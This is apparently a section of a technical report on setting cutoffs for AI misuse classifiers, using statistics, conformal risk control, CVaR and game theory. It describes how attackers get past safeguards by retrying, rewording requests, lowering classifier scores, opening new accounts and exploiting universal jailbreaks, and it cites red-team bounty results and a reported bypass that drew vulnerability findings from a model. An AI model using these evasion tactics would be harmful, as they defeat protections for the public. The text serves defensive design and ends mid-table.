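### What a clean test can prove

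Suppose a classifier catches all n attacks in a test, and the attacks are independent. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this clean result is (1 − m)^n. The largest m that would still give a clean result 5 per cent of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n once n is above about 30. This is an upper limit on the miss rate with 95 per cent confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has the side effect that the researchers are looking for.

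To certify a miss rate of 0.05 per cent, a platform must test the classifier on about 6,000 attacks without a miss. To certify 0.0013 per cent, it needs about 230,000. If the classifier misses one attack, these numbers rise to about 9,500 and 365,000.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a "pessimistic" cutoff, set at the lowest score among 100 harmful texts so that the classifier misses none of them. The 3/n limit still applies when the cutoff comes from the test data, so up to 3 per cent of new texts from the same source could score below it. On average about 1 per cent would, because a new text is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 101 texts.

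Every cutoff below the lowest score in the test set catches all n attacks and has the same limit of 3/n, but false refusals keep rising as the cutoff falls. If a platform uses the limit in place of m(τ) in the CVaR formula, the best cutoff is therefore never below the lowest test score. In the worked example, the lowest score among 7,000 test attacks would typically be about 1.3, well above the CVaR cutoff of 0.80. The test set would need about 52,000 attacks for the lowest score to reach 0.80.

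An upper limit can also be far above the true rate. With 7,000 attacks and a cutoff of 1.3, using the limit gives an estimate that misses add about $21 million to CVaR, when the true figure is about $5 million. Drug companies have the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they use 3/n to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in trials, which can make them look more common than they are.

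### How test attacks differ from real ones

Test attacks are rarely independent. Suppose a set of 6,000 consists of 60 strategies with 100 variations of each. If the variations of a strategy always succeed or fail together, the test has only 60 independent results, and a test with no misses gives an upper limit on the miss rate of about 5 per cent instead of 0.05 per cent.

The attacks used in tests may not be typical of real attacks. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports tests of Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety classifier from Meta, on two collections. The classifier missed 15 per cent of a curated set of violations and 46 per cent of the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, with nearly the same false-refusal rate on both. Its categories of harmful content only partly cover the ways an agent can break its rules. On a mixture of the two collections, the miss rate could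 be anywhere from 15 to 46 per cent, depending on the proportions, and nobody knows what mixture real attackers would produce.

Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had sought weapons information. None of these red-teamers' exchanges were in the training data. With the cutoff set to flag 0.1 per cent of WildChat, the best probe missed about 1.4 per cent of the red-team exchanges, or roughly 100. A test set of this size is large enough to rank classifiers with miss rates near 1 per cent, but not to confirm a rate a thousand times lower. The results for combined classifiers are also slightly too favourable, because the researchers chose the weights that worked best on the same test set.

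A miss in production usually goes unnoticed because it looks like any other exchange that the classifier allowed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns against treating "zero events detected" as proof of safety and recommends checking how thoroughly anyone looked. A thorough search is impractical here because random auditing would require reading too many exchanges. If one exchange in ten million is a catastrophic attempt and the classifier misses a tenth of these attempts, one exchange in 100 million is a miss. Auditors would have to read about 300 million random exchanges to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a miss.

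### What red-team discoveries count

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues report how many serious weaknesses the testers found, but give no confidence intervals. The intervals in the table assume that discoveries are independent and equally likely on every query (a Poisson model).

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
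|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The testers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. Language models graded the answers. The query totals include only testers who had more than 5 per cent of their queries refused, which leaves out people who were probably using the programme for something else.

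The intervals for the first two systems overlap almost completely. If they were equally hard to break, the newer one would still have two or fewer of the 15 discoveries about a quarter of the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence of an improvement. They had 8 discoveries in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in their favour between 4 and 5 per cent of the time.

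The campaigns also differed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the top bounty to $35,000. These changes probably made the testers more effective, so the counts may understate how well the later systems work.

Discoveries per query are not a miss rate, because they count attack strategies rather than the harmful exchanges that the classifier lets through. Suppose testers send 100,000 queries, half of them harmful, and the classifier lets through 2,500 of the harmful ones. The miss rate is 5 per cent. If only one tester develops these partial successes into an attack that gets six questions answered, the discovery rate is 0.01 per thousand queries, about the same as in the table.

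A stricter classifier also raises the total number of queries, because it puts more testers over the 5 per cent refusal line and their queries are then counted. This lowers the discovery rate if those testers find nothing new. The number of attacks found also depends on who is looking. No attack from the bounty programme got the cascade to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's. Experts outside the programme did find universal attacks on the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

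In the annual loss model, λ counts attempts, and a determined attacker may send thousands of queries in one attempt. If attackers were as skilled as the testers and each sent 1,000 queries, about 0.5 per cent of them would succeed at the final system's discovery rate (interval 0.01 to 2.8 per cent). If each sent 10,000 queries, about 5 per cent would succeed. To get m(τ) from these figures, a platform also needs to assume how many queries an attacker sends per attempt.

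### Setting a cutoff with a guarantee

Conformal risk control is a way to turn a set of test attacks directly into a cutoff. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for any loss that has a maximum and never rises as a system becomes more cautious. To keep the miss rate below a target ε, a platform would do the following:

1. Collect n attacks and score them with the classifier.
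2. For each possible cutoff, count the attacks it misses, add one, and divide by n + 1.
3. Use the highest cutoff at which the result is no more than ε. If there is none, block everything.

With 999 attacks and a target of 1 per cent, the cutoff may miss nine, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1 per cent.

The extra one allows for the possibility that the classifier misses the next attack. If the next attack were added to the other 999, the highest cutoff that misses at most 1 per cent of all 1,000 would be at least as high as the procedure's cutoff. If the attacks are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter, the next attack is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its chance of being missed is at most 1 per cent.

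This guarantee is an average over both the test set and the next attack, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. A platform with an unlucky test set could have a higher miss rate. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10 per cent on the share of tumour pixels that a model missed in medical images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed an average of 9.87 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded the limit.

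A stricter guarantee keeps the miss rate below the target for, say, 95 per cent of test sets. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) recommends it when a single violation would do serious harm and there are enough examples, since it typically needs more of them. For a target of 0.05 per cent, a guarantee on the average miss rate needs at least 1,999 attacks, and the stricter one needs about 6,000. For a target of 0.0013 per cent, they need about 77,000 and 230,000 respectively.

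The average guarantee may be enough for choosing a cutoff. Outside saturation, CVaR rises in proportion to the miss rate, so uncertainty about the miss rate affects CVaR only through the average miss rate. A regulator who must rely on one company's certificate has more reason to ask for the stricter guarantee.

The target has to be set as a share of catastrophic attempts, not of all exchanges. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to AI agents that operate mobile apps, and limits the share of all actions that are both harmful and carried out. A limit of 1 per cent is meaningful in that setting, but if only one exchange in ten million is a catastrophic attempt, a platform could meet it without blocking anything.

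The method can control false refusals instead of missed attacks, and benign examples are plentiful. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) did this for email screening in *ConformalGuard*. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, the false-positive rate fell from 4.0 to 0.8 per cent, but the share of bad emails that got through rose from 6.2 to 12.5 per cent. Some classifiers return only a verdict, with no score to put a cutoff on. For these, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) proposes searching for a system prompt with a certified miss rate below the target.

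Total cost is harder to control than misses alone, because it can both rise and fall as the cutoff moves in one direction. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for such losses their procedure can produce an expected loss close to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives a guarantee that depends on how little the chosen cutoff changes when one example is added or removed. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) instead requires a sample that is large relative to the number of candidate cutoffs.

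For misuse, exchangeability is the weakest part of the argument. Recent refinements such as *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) still assume it, but real attacks are not random draws from a company's red-team files, even before attackers respond to the classifier. If 1 per cent of real attacks are of a kind absent from the test set, and the classifier misses all of them, the true miss rate is at least 1 per cent, 20 times a target of 0.05 per cent. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to correct a known mismatch between test and real attacks by giving some test examples more weight, but no weighting can represent a kind of attack that isn't in the set.

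### Guarantees for CVaR itself

Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, put an upper limit on CVaR by calculating it for a pessimistic version of the loss distribution. They sort the observed losses and, for each one, calculate an upper limit on the probability of a larger loss. These limits all hold at once with a chosen confidence, such as 95 per cent. They assign any probability above the largest observed loss to the largest possible loss. To compare several cutoffs, they require more confidence for each one, so that all the CVaR limits hold together.

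If a platform has n years of records and no catastrophe, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the yearly probability of a loss larger than any it has seen is about 3/n. At α = 0.99, CVaR is the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, and 3/n is at least 1 per cent until n reaches about 300. For about the first 300 years, the upper limit on CVaR is therefore the largest possible loss, whatever the cutoff. If losses have no maximum, the limit is infinite.

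The limits can also be loose for ordinary losses. In a test on labelling objects in photographs, the best method that Snell and colleagues tried gave an upper limit of 0.419 on the CVaR, when the actual figure was 0.207.

Chen and colleagues' method for toxic text gives tighter limits, but its guarantee holds only for large samples. They tested it on 10,000 prompts, using one toxicity model in place of human raters and a deliberately biased copy of that model for the automatic scores. The method kept CVaR within the target at α = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and needed fewer attempts to produce an acceptable reply than the more cautious methods. They didn't test α = 0.99, where only 60 of the 6,000 prompts used to set the cutoff would have been in the tail.

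Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, tested the same method using only 200 examples to set the cutoff. On three datasets, it kept CVaR within the target in about 84 per cent of trials, short of the intended 90 per cent.

Their own method works for samples of any size. The sorted losses of n examples divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 intervals, and every way of distributing future losses among these intervals is equally likely. Counting each future loss as the highest value in its interval gives an upper limit on CVaR. In the same trials, the method kept CVaR within the target 92 to 96 per cent of the time and was much less cautious than the approach of Snell and colleagues. But the top interval still ends at the largest possible loss, and future cases must still come from the same population as the examples.

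### Prediction sets and VaR

Some conformal methods give a set of possible answers instead of a single one. For a misuse classifier, the set could contain "benign", "harmful" or both. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that well-designed sets contain all the information needed by a decision-maker who cares about VaR. The best rule is to choose the action whose worst outcome, across the answers in the set, is least bad. If a miss is worse than a false refusal, the platform should block whenever the set contains "harmful".

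The prediction sets only have to contain the right answer in a fraction α of cases. When one exchange in ten million is harmful, a set that contains only "benign" is right 99.99999 per cent of the time. At α = 0.99, VaR leaves out losses this rare, so the best sets never contain "harmful" and the platform never blocks anything.

If the platform instead required the sets to be right for 99.95 per cent of harmful exchanges, that would be the same as limiting the miss rate to 0.05 per cent, which conformal risk control already does. Kiyani and colleagues leave CVaR to future work.

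### Performance metrics for rare events

A developer can also choose the cutoff that maximises a standard performance metric on test data. F1, a common choice, is high only if most flags are correct and the classifier catches most harmful exchanges. In *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, Nikolopoulos (2025) simulated how the best cutoff changes as events become rarer, from one case in a hundred to one in a million. For a forecaster with an AUROC of about 0.90, the cutoff with the best F1 rose from about 0.55 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the cutoff by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which some researchers recommend for rare events, produced almost the same rise.

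The worked example has one attack per 200 million exchanges. The cutoff with the best F1 is about 5.9, and it misses 82 per cent of attacks because attacks are so rare that almost any lower cutoff would make nearly all flags false.

Nikolopoulos proposes maximising a different metric, which in the notation used here is

(1 − m(τ)) / (w · F(τ) + 1 − w),

where w, between 0 and 1, sets how much false refusals count. The base rate does not appear in the formula, so the best cutoff doesn't drift as attacks become rarer. Nikolopoulos justifies this by arguing that in many high-stakes settings the cost of a miss grows in inverse proportion to how often the event occurs.

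If that isn't true of misuse, the cutoff should drift somewhat. In the worked example, the expected-cost rule raises the cutoff by 0.46 when attempts become ten times rarer and the cost of a catastrophe stays the same. The problem with F1 is that its cutoff drifts without regard to what the errors cost.

In the worked example, the proposed metric with w = 0.5 gives a cutoff of 2.5, which misses 0.6 per cent of attacks, about 12 times as many as the expected-cost cutoff of 1.72. Setting w to about 0.02 gives the expected-cost cutoff, but finding that value of w requires the same estimates of costs and attack frequency as the expected-cost rule.

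## Attackers who respond to the cutoff

The cutoffs derived so far assume that attackers send the same requests wherever the platform sets the cutoff. In practice, attackers learn from refusals. An attacker can reword a request, send it again, open a new account or switch to another subject, and each of these changes the distribution of losses that the CVaR calculation treats as fixed.

### How much adaptation a confidence level covers

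CVaR allows for some change in attackers' behavior. Its dual form shows that, at α = 0.99, it covers scenarios becoming up to 100 times as likely. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes this as "guarding" against every distribution in a set. In the worked example, where the CVaR cutoff is 0.80, the 100-fold allowance covers an attacker who makes 100 independent tries, or one who has learned to lower the scores of harmful exchanges by about 1.2 points.

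Attackers may do better than that. The next table shows what happens if they make 1,000 independent tries or lower the average score of a harmful exchange from 5 to 3.

| Attacker | Success rate, cutoff 1.72 | Success rate, cutoff 0.80 | Yearly chance of a catastrophe, cutoff 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 0.05% | 0.0013% | 1 in 1.5 million |
| 1,000 tries | 40% | 1.3% | 1 in 1,500 |
| One try, with evasion | 10% | 1.4% | 1 in 1,450 |
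| 1,000 tries, with evasion | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 1 in 20 |

At the CVaR cutoff, retries and evasion each multiply attackers' success rate by about 1,000, while α = 0.99 allows for a factor of about 100. Together they make success almost certain, so CVaR effectively reaches its maximum.

The lower cutoff still helps a great deal against evasion alone. The platform's expected loss is about $9 million a year at a cutoff of 0.80 and $50 million at 1.72. But this protection is partly luck. The allowance set by α is a multiple of the miss rate, whereas evasion lowers scores, and the same drop in scores multiplies a small miss rate by more than a large one. At α = 0.999, the cutoff falls to 0.34 and the allowance rises to 1,000, but the two-point drop in scores now multiplies misses by nearly 2,500. At α = 0.9999, the allowance is large enough, but the platform refuses 55 per cent of benign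 requests. As α approaches 1, CVaR becomes the worst loss possible under the model, as *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) points out.

An attacker's retries are rarely independent, because rewording a request doesn't change what it asks for. If half the variance in scores comes from the substance of the request and half from its wording, the chance that at least one of a thousand rewordings succeeds is about 0.6 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent if the tries were independent. That is still about 450 times the chance of success with a single try.

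### A game in which the platform moves first

A platform that expects attackers to respond to its cutoff can plan for this by modeling the situation as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before replying. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, apply this model to spam filters and explain why two alternatives can go wrong. One is to assume that attackers want to do the defender as much damage as possible. This is often too pessimistic, because a fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of what an email provider wants. The other is to look for a Nash equilibrium, in which both sides move at once and neither can gain by changing its move alone. Playing the equilibrium move gives the defender no guarantee if the attacker can probe the filter before acting, as anyone with an account can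 do with a misuse classifier.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe the reply. Someone whom a classifier would reject alters their data only if the change costs less than acceptance is worth to them. To apply this to a misuse classifier, suppose that lowering a score costs the attacker k per point and that success is worth V. An attacker whose request scores x, above the cutoff, will evade the classifier if

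(x − τ)k < V.

Everyone within b = V/k points of the cutoff therefore gets through. The miss rate is m(τ + b) instead of m(τ), and a platform that foresees this minimises

NcF(τ) + λD · m(τ + b).

With the two bell curves of the worked example, this is the original problem with the curves b points closer together. The equilibrium cutoff is

τ = [(5 − b)²/2 + ln(Nc/(λD))] / (5 − b).

If attackers can lower their scores by two points, the false-refusal rates are 42 per cent under the expected-cost rule and 91 per cent under the CVaR rule, as given earlier for a separation of 3. The expected-cost cutoff falls to 0.20, with an expected loss of $5.5 million a year. The CVaR cutoff at α = 0.99 falls to −1.34, with an expected loss of $9.1 million a year, slightly more than if the platform had left it at 0.80. Once the model includes the attackers' best reply, also multiplying D by 100 duplicates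 some of the caution.

A platform that keeps retuning its cutoff on recent data, instead of anticipating how attackers will respond, can lower it well below the equilibrium. Evading attackers in this model stop just below the cutoff, so in last month's data a tiny reduction always seems to catch all of them while refusing almost no additional benign users. But the attackers move below each new cutoff, and the platform refuses more and more benign users as it keeps lowering it.

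A platform can sometimes set a higher cutoff when attackers are strategic, because some of them give up. Suppose evasion is impossible and an attempt costs the attacker a thousandth of what success is worth. Nobody will try once the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent, which a cutoff of 1.91 achieves. The false-refusal rate is then 2.8 per cent, compared with the 4.3 per cent the platform needed when it assumed attackers would try regardless. But if success is worth 100,000 times the cost of trying, as it may be to someone intent on mass murder, deterrence requires a cutoff of about 0.74. The false refusals would then cost $2.3 million, so the platform does better to stay at 1.72 and accept some attempts.

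### Attackers who choose their target

Attackers can also choose their targets in response to the cutoffs. *Optimal Personalized Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2015) studies an organisation that sets a separate email cutoff for each employee. The attacker can email only a few people without raising the alarm, and picks those with the highest expected damage, which is the chance that an email gets through multiplied by the damage if it does. Laszka and colleagues prove that the best defence makes this product equal for a group of employees, so the attacker gains nothing by switching among them. Employees who are much more or less valuable as targets get the cutoffs that suit them individually.

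The same reasoning applies to areas of misuse. Suppose the worked example's traffic divides evenly between biology, where a catastrophe costs $10 billion, and cybersecurity, where it costs $1 billion. A platform that expects attackers to divide evenly as well would set cutoffs of 1.72 for biology and 2.18 for cybersecurity. The expected damage from one attempt would be $5.1 million in biology and $2.4 million in cybersecurity, so attackers who want to do the most damage would all choose biology. The equilibrium cutoffs are about 1.63 and 2.33, which equalize the expected damage at about $3.8 million. False refusals rise from 4.3 to 5.2 per cent in biology and fall from 1.5 to 1.0 per cent in cybersecurity, and the platform's expected loss drops from $0.55 million to $0.50 million.

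Laszka and colleagues report a clear improvement on two email datasets, regardless of the number of targets, but they compare personal cutoffs with a single cutoff for everyone. Some of the improvement may therefore come from personalising the cutoffs, which would help even against attackers who chose their targets at random. *Optimizing Personalized Email Filtering Thresholds to Mitigate Sequential Spear Phishing Attacks* (Zhao et al.) extends the problem to attackers who send one email after another, which is closer to how people probe an AI model.

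### Randomised cutoffs

If attackers can find a fixed cutoff and stop just short of it, the platform might choose its cutoff at random for each request. Here is a small game with invented payoffs. The platform loses 6 from false refusals if it uses a strict cutoff and 1 if it uses a lenient one. The attacker can send a mild request, which passes under either cutoff, or a strong one, which passes only under the lenient one. If the request is mild, the attacker gains 1 and the platform loses 1. If a strong request passes, the attacker gains 4 and the platform loses 10. If the platform catches it, the attacker loses 2.

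| Platform's cutoff | Attacker's reply | False refusals | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lenient | Strong | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Always strict | Mild | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Strict half the time | Mild | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

If the platform is strict with probability q, a strong request is worth 4(1 − q) − 2q to the attacker. This drops to 1, the value of a mild request, when q is one half. By being strict a little more than half the time, the platform deters strong requests as well as the strict cutoff does, with not much more than half the downside.

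Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, solve a larger version of this game using the ROC curves of a real network intrusion detector. Attackers choose how intense an attack to launch, such as how many passwords to try per second. Randomising the cutoff reduced the defender's expected loss by 5 to 20 per cent, and by 15 per cent on average, compared with the best fixed cutoff that accounted for the attackers' response. This assumed that the defender committed to the probabilities and the attacker knew them. In the password example, the defender used a high cutoff 54 per cent of the time and lower ones often enough that the attacker more than halved the intensity of the attack. A larger penalty for being caught let the defender use the low cutoffs less often.

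The penalty matters even more when attackers can retry. Suppose an attacker in the small game can keep sending the strong request but loses 2 each time it fails. The attacker gives up only if the platform is strict at least 60 per cent of the time, which raises the platform's total loss from 4.5 to 5.0. If the attacker loses nothing on failed tries, the strong request eventually gets through unless the platform is always strict, so randomising doesn't help. Drawing the cutoff once per account instead of once per request would remove most of the benefit of retrying, though an attacker with many accounts would still get many draws.

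Randomising the cutoff also depends on the attacker being willing to send a weaker request. Someone who wants only the strong request will send it under any cutoff. Against that attacker, the loss is 8.5 if the cutoff is strict half the time, compared with 6 if it is always strict. The attackers who matter most in the worked example are probably of this kind, since a harmless answer about virology is of no use to someone who wants a weapon. Randomised cutoffs therefore suit fraud and spam better than catastrophic misuse.

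*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) randomises over whole classifiers instead of cutoffs. It proves that the best random mixture is never worse than the best single classifier, because a mixture can put all its weight on one. In tests on housing and credit data, mixtures of two decision trees did better than the best single tree when gaming the classifier was moderately hard. When gaming was very hard, nobody did it, and when it was very easy, everybody could game both trees. Adding more trees helped little. A misuse platform could choose at random between two classifiers that miss different attacks, although a cascade that refuses a request if either one flags it would catch more attacks and produce more false refusals.

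### Robustness to an unknown response

All these games require the platform to know how hard it is for attackers to evade the classifier. If it doesn't know, it can look for a cutoff that does reasonably well across many possible responses. Researchers study this problem under the name "performative prediction", which covers settings where a deployed model changes the data it later receives. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, start from a model of how people respond and then choose the decision with the lowest loss under the worst response close to the predicted one. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) measures closeness by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

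This fits evasion better than CVaR's multiplier does, since it allows scores to move, but it can be extremely pessimistic. In the worked example, suppose an attacker can lower the scores of harmful exchanges by an average of 0.1 points. The attacker does the most damage by moving only the scores nearest the cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.80, this lets through 4.7 per cent of attacks, over 3,000 times the original miss rate. The platform still has to decide how large a movement to allow for, which is no easier to justify than the choice of α.

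*Adaptive Conditional Residual Sampling for Spectral Risk Optimisation under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Kurbucz, 2026) combines CVaR with a distribution that depends on the decision. The method minimises expected cost plus a multiple of CVaR, using a limited number of outcomes drawn from a simulator. On 60 test problems, its average normalised gap from the best solution was 11.8 per cent, compared with 22 to 42 per cent for five alternatives. Kurbucz observes that earlier work on performative prediction typically covers only average losses, and often accepts a decision that retraining would not change, which may not be the best one.

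None of the tests involve security, and a platform with one cutoff has little need for a better search method. To apply this approach, someone would have to write a program that simulates how attackers respond to each cutoff, and the answer would depend mostly on that program. The method's own model of the response also can't represent a tail index that changes with the decision. The index could change if a stricter cutoff drove away amateurs and left only the most dangerous attackers.

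Responses may also build up over time. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a classifier whose current criteria affect how hard it will be to evade later. For a misuse classifier, a very strict cutoff might lead many annoyed but harmless users to look for ways around it and share what they find, which would make evasion easier for everyone. In the equilibrium formula, b would then rise as τ falls, so the best cutoff would be higher than the formula gives for a fixed b.

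### Fable 5's withdrawal and return

Governments also respond to a platform's safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

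Fable came back on 1 July with the retrained cybersecurity classifier, which blocks the reported technique over 99 per cent of the time in exchange for more false alarms. A 99 per cent block rate would not stop someone who could retry freely. If each try had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeded. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

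According to Anthropic, the bypass did little harm even before the fix. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so D, which counts only the harm a model adds, was close to zero for this technique. The bypass still took the model offline for nearly three weeks. A platform that expects governments to react to any publicised bypass therefore has a reason to use a lower cutoff than the harm from misuse would justify, and to find bypasses before others publish them. Anthropic opened a reward programme on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws, and promised to monitor reports around the clock. It will begin deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

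### Hidden safeguards and charges for refusals

An attacker learns from a refusal that the last attempt failed, and retries depend on that feedback. A platform could withhold it by giving a worse answer without disclosing that it has done so. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a policy of this kind for AI research but reversed it a day later, after researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic now says on its help page that fallbacks, including those for frontier model development, are meant to be visible.

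Hiding a safeguard makes each false alarm more expensive, because a benign user may rely on the bad answer. Suppose this raises the cost of a false alarm in the worked example from $1 to $20. The expected-cost cutoff then rises from 1.72 to 2.32, and about seven times as many attacks get through on the first try. The secrecy would have to hinder attackers enough to offset this increase. It might hinder novices that much, because they can't tell a good answer from a subtly wrong one, but it would probably hinder experts much less. Hidden safeguards also make outside testing harder. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the days after Fable 5 launched, even professional testers could not readily tell whether it or a weaker model was answering them.

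A platform can keep its cutoff secret and still let users see when it has refused them. But Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because details leak and outsiders can infer them from a classifier's decisions. In Geary and Gouk's experiments, keeping a single classifier secret at first worked at least as well as randomising. Once people pooled what they had learned, its advantage disappeared within 100 observations, even though one report in twenty was wrong. Attackers also share findings, so a platform should probably choose its cutoff as if attackers knew it.

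Platforms can also discourage probing by charging for it. Anthropic bills Fable users for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-development classifiers block before the model produces any output. It says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that these categories have the fewest false positives. It doesn't charge for requests blocked at that stage in other categories, including cybersecurity.

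In the randomised game, a loss on every failed try kept retries from defeating the platform. Charges for refused requests are probably too small to do this against a serious attacker. At a hypothetical 5 cents per refusal, a thousand refused tries would cost $50. Charges are better suited to stopping mass probing, since ten million refused automated requests would cost $500,000. Benign users would also pay for requests refused by mistake. At the CVaR cutoff in the worked example, the platform would earn about $106,000 a year from 2.1 million false refusals.

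### Bans and identity checks

Using evidence from a whole account can limit retries more effectively than lowering the cutoff for single requests. But bans need a higher cutoff than refusals do. At the CVaR cutoff, a benign user who makes 100 requests a year gets about 21 refusals, so banning people after ten would remove nearly everyone.

Suppose the platform refuses requests that score above 0.80 and bans an account after two requests that score above 4. About 3 benign requests in 100,000 score above 4, so if these errors are independent, the platform wrongly bans about one account in 200,000 each year. Of harmful requests, 84 per cent score above 4, so an attacker gets an average of 2.4 tries per account and would need about 420 accounts to make a thousand tries.

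How well this defence works depends on the cost of a new account. If accounts are free, bans are only a nuisance. If identity checks raise the cost to $100 per account, an attacker must spend $42,000 on 420 accounts for a 1.3 per cent chance of success.

Evasion undermines bans as well as refusals. If attackers can lower their average score to 3, only 16 per cent of their requests score above 4. Each account then has about a 15 per cent chance of getting a harmful request through before the ban, so an attacker needs six or seven accounts on average to succeed. The independence assumption is also too favourable to the platform. A virologist whose work keeps producing high scores would lose their account quickly, so the platform should review an account before banning it, or at least allow an appeal.

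### The misuse safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines retries, bans and updates in one argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example involves a hypothetical developer and novice attackers with less than $30,000. On that budget, the banned attacker above, who needs $42,000 for a thousand tries, would run out of money before completing them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for similar arguments about misuse.

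Instead of a miss rate, the argument rests on the time it takes to get past the safeguards:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get answers to them, and the developer records how many answers each one gets as the hours go by.
3. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The developer adds this time to the red-teamers' totals whenever the system would have banned them, without actually interrupting their work.
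4. A model combines the delay with estimates of how long attackers are willing to persist, and gives the expected harm per year with and without the AI system.

For example, suppose a project needs 60 answers and an attacker can use two a day. Without safeguards, the project takes 30 days. If each answer also takes a day of evasion, it takes 90. If 40 per cent of would-be attackers would spend 30 days on it but only 10 per cent would spend 90, the safeguards stop three quarters of those who would otherwise have finished. A miss rate that allows for retries would still be 100 per cent, because every attacker who persists eventually gets every answer.

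Evading the safeguards can suddenly become faster if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request. Clymer and colleagues simulate this by having all the safeguards fail at once. With their example figures, the expected harm takes three months to cross the developer's limit, because most projects are slow and those already under way are far from finished. A developer who fixes the problem or restricts access within one month therefore stays within the limit. Their hypothetical developer also updates its classifiers every 24 hours with newly found jailbreaks, pays people to report them, and buys them on the black market if the price falls to what a novice could afford.

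Fixing evasion quickly can cost much less than keeping the cutoff permanently lower. In the worked example, at a cutoff of 0.80, evasion that lowers scores to an average of 3 adds about $6.9 million a year to expected harm. If it happens once a year and the platform fixes it within a month, the added harm is about $570,000. The CVaR rule would instead lower the cutoff to −1.34 all year, which would increase the cost of false refusals by $7 million.

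This comparison assumes that attacks are spread evenly over the year. Clymer and colleagues make a similar assumption, that releasing a jailbreak doesn't change how often people attempt misuse. But attackers could wait for a jailbreak and then strike at once. If a year's attempts fell within the month before the fix, the added harm would return to $6.9 million. Attackers could also collect answers before the fix and use them later, with much the same effect.

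The argument is weakest for attacks that need only a few answers. Clymer and colleagues say that a developer probably couldn't respond quickly enough if an attacker could cause large-scale harm soon after getting through, and they leave such threats as an open problem. Bans and fixes come too late for an attacker who needs one answer and gets it on the first try. Only the model's own refusals and the classifier can stop that attacker, so the choice of cutoff matters most for this kind of attack.

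## Other threshold rules, and whose losses count

CVaR is one of several ways to pick a point on a classifier's ROC curve. The table compares it with six others on the worked example, which has ten million benign requests a year, a cost of $1 per false refusal, and one attempt every twenty years at a catastrophe costing $10 billion. The last column shows the confidence level at which CVaR gives the same cutoff.

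| Rule | Objective | What the platform must know | Cutoff | Matching α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Lowest average loss | Both error rates, both costs, attack frequency | 1.72 | 0 |
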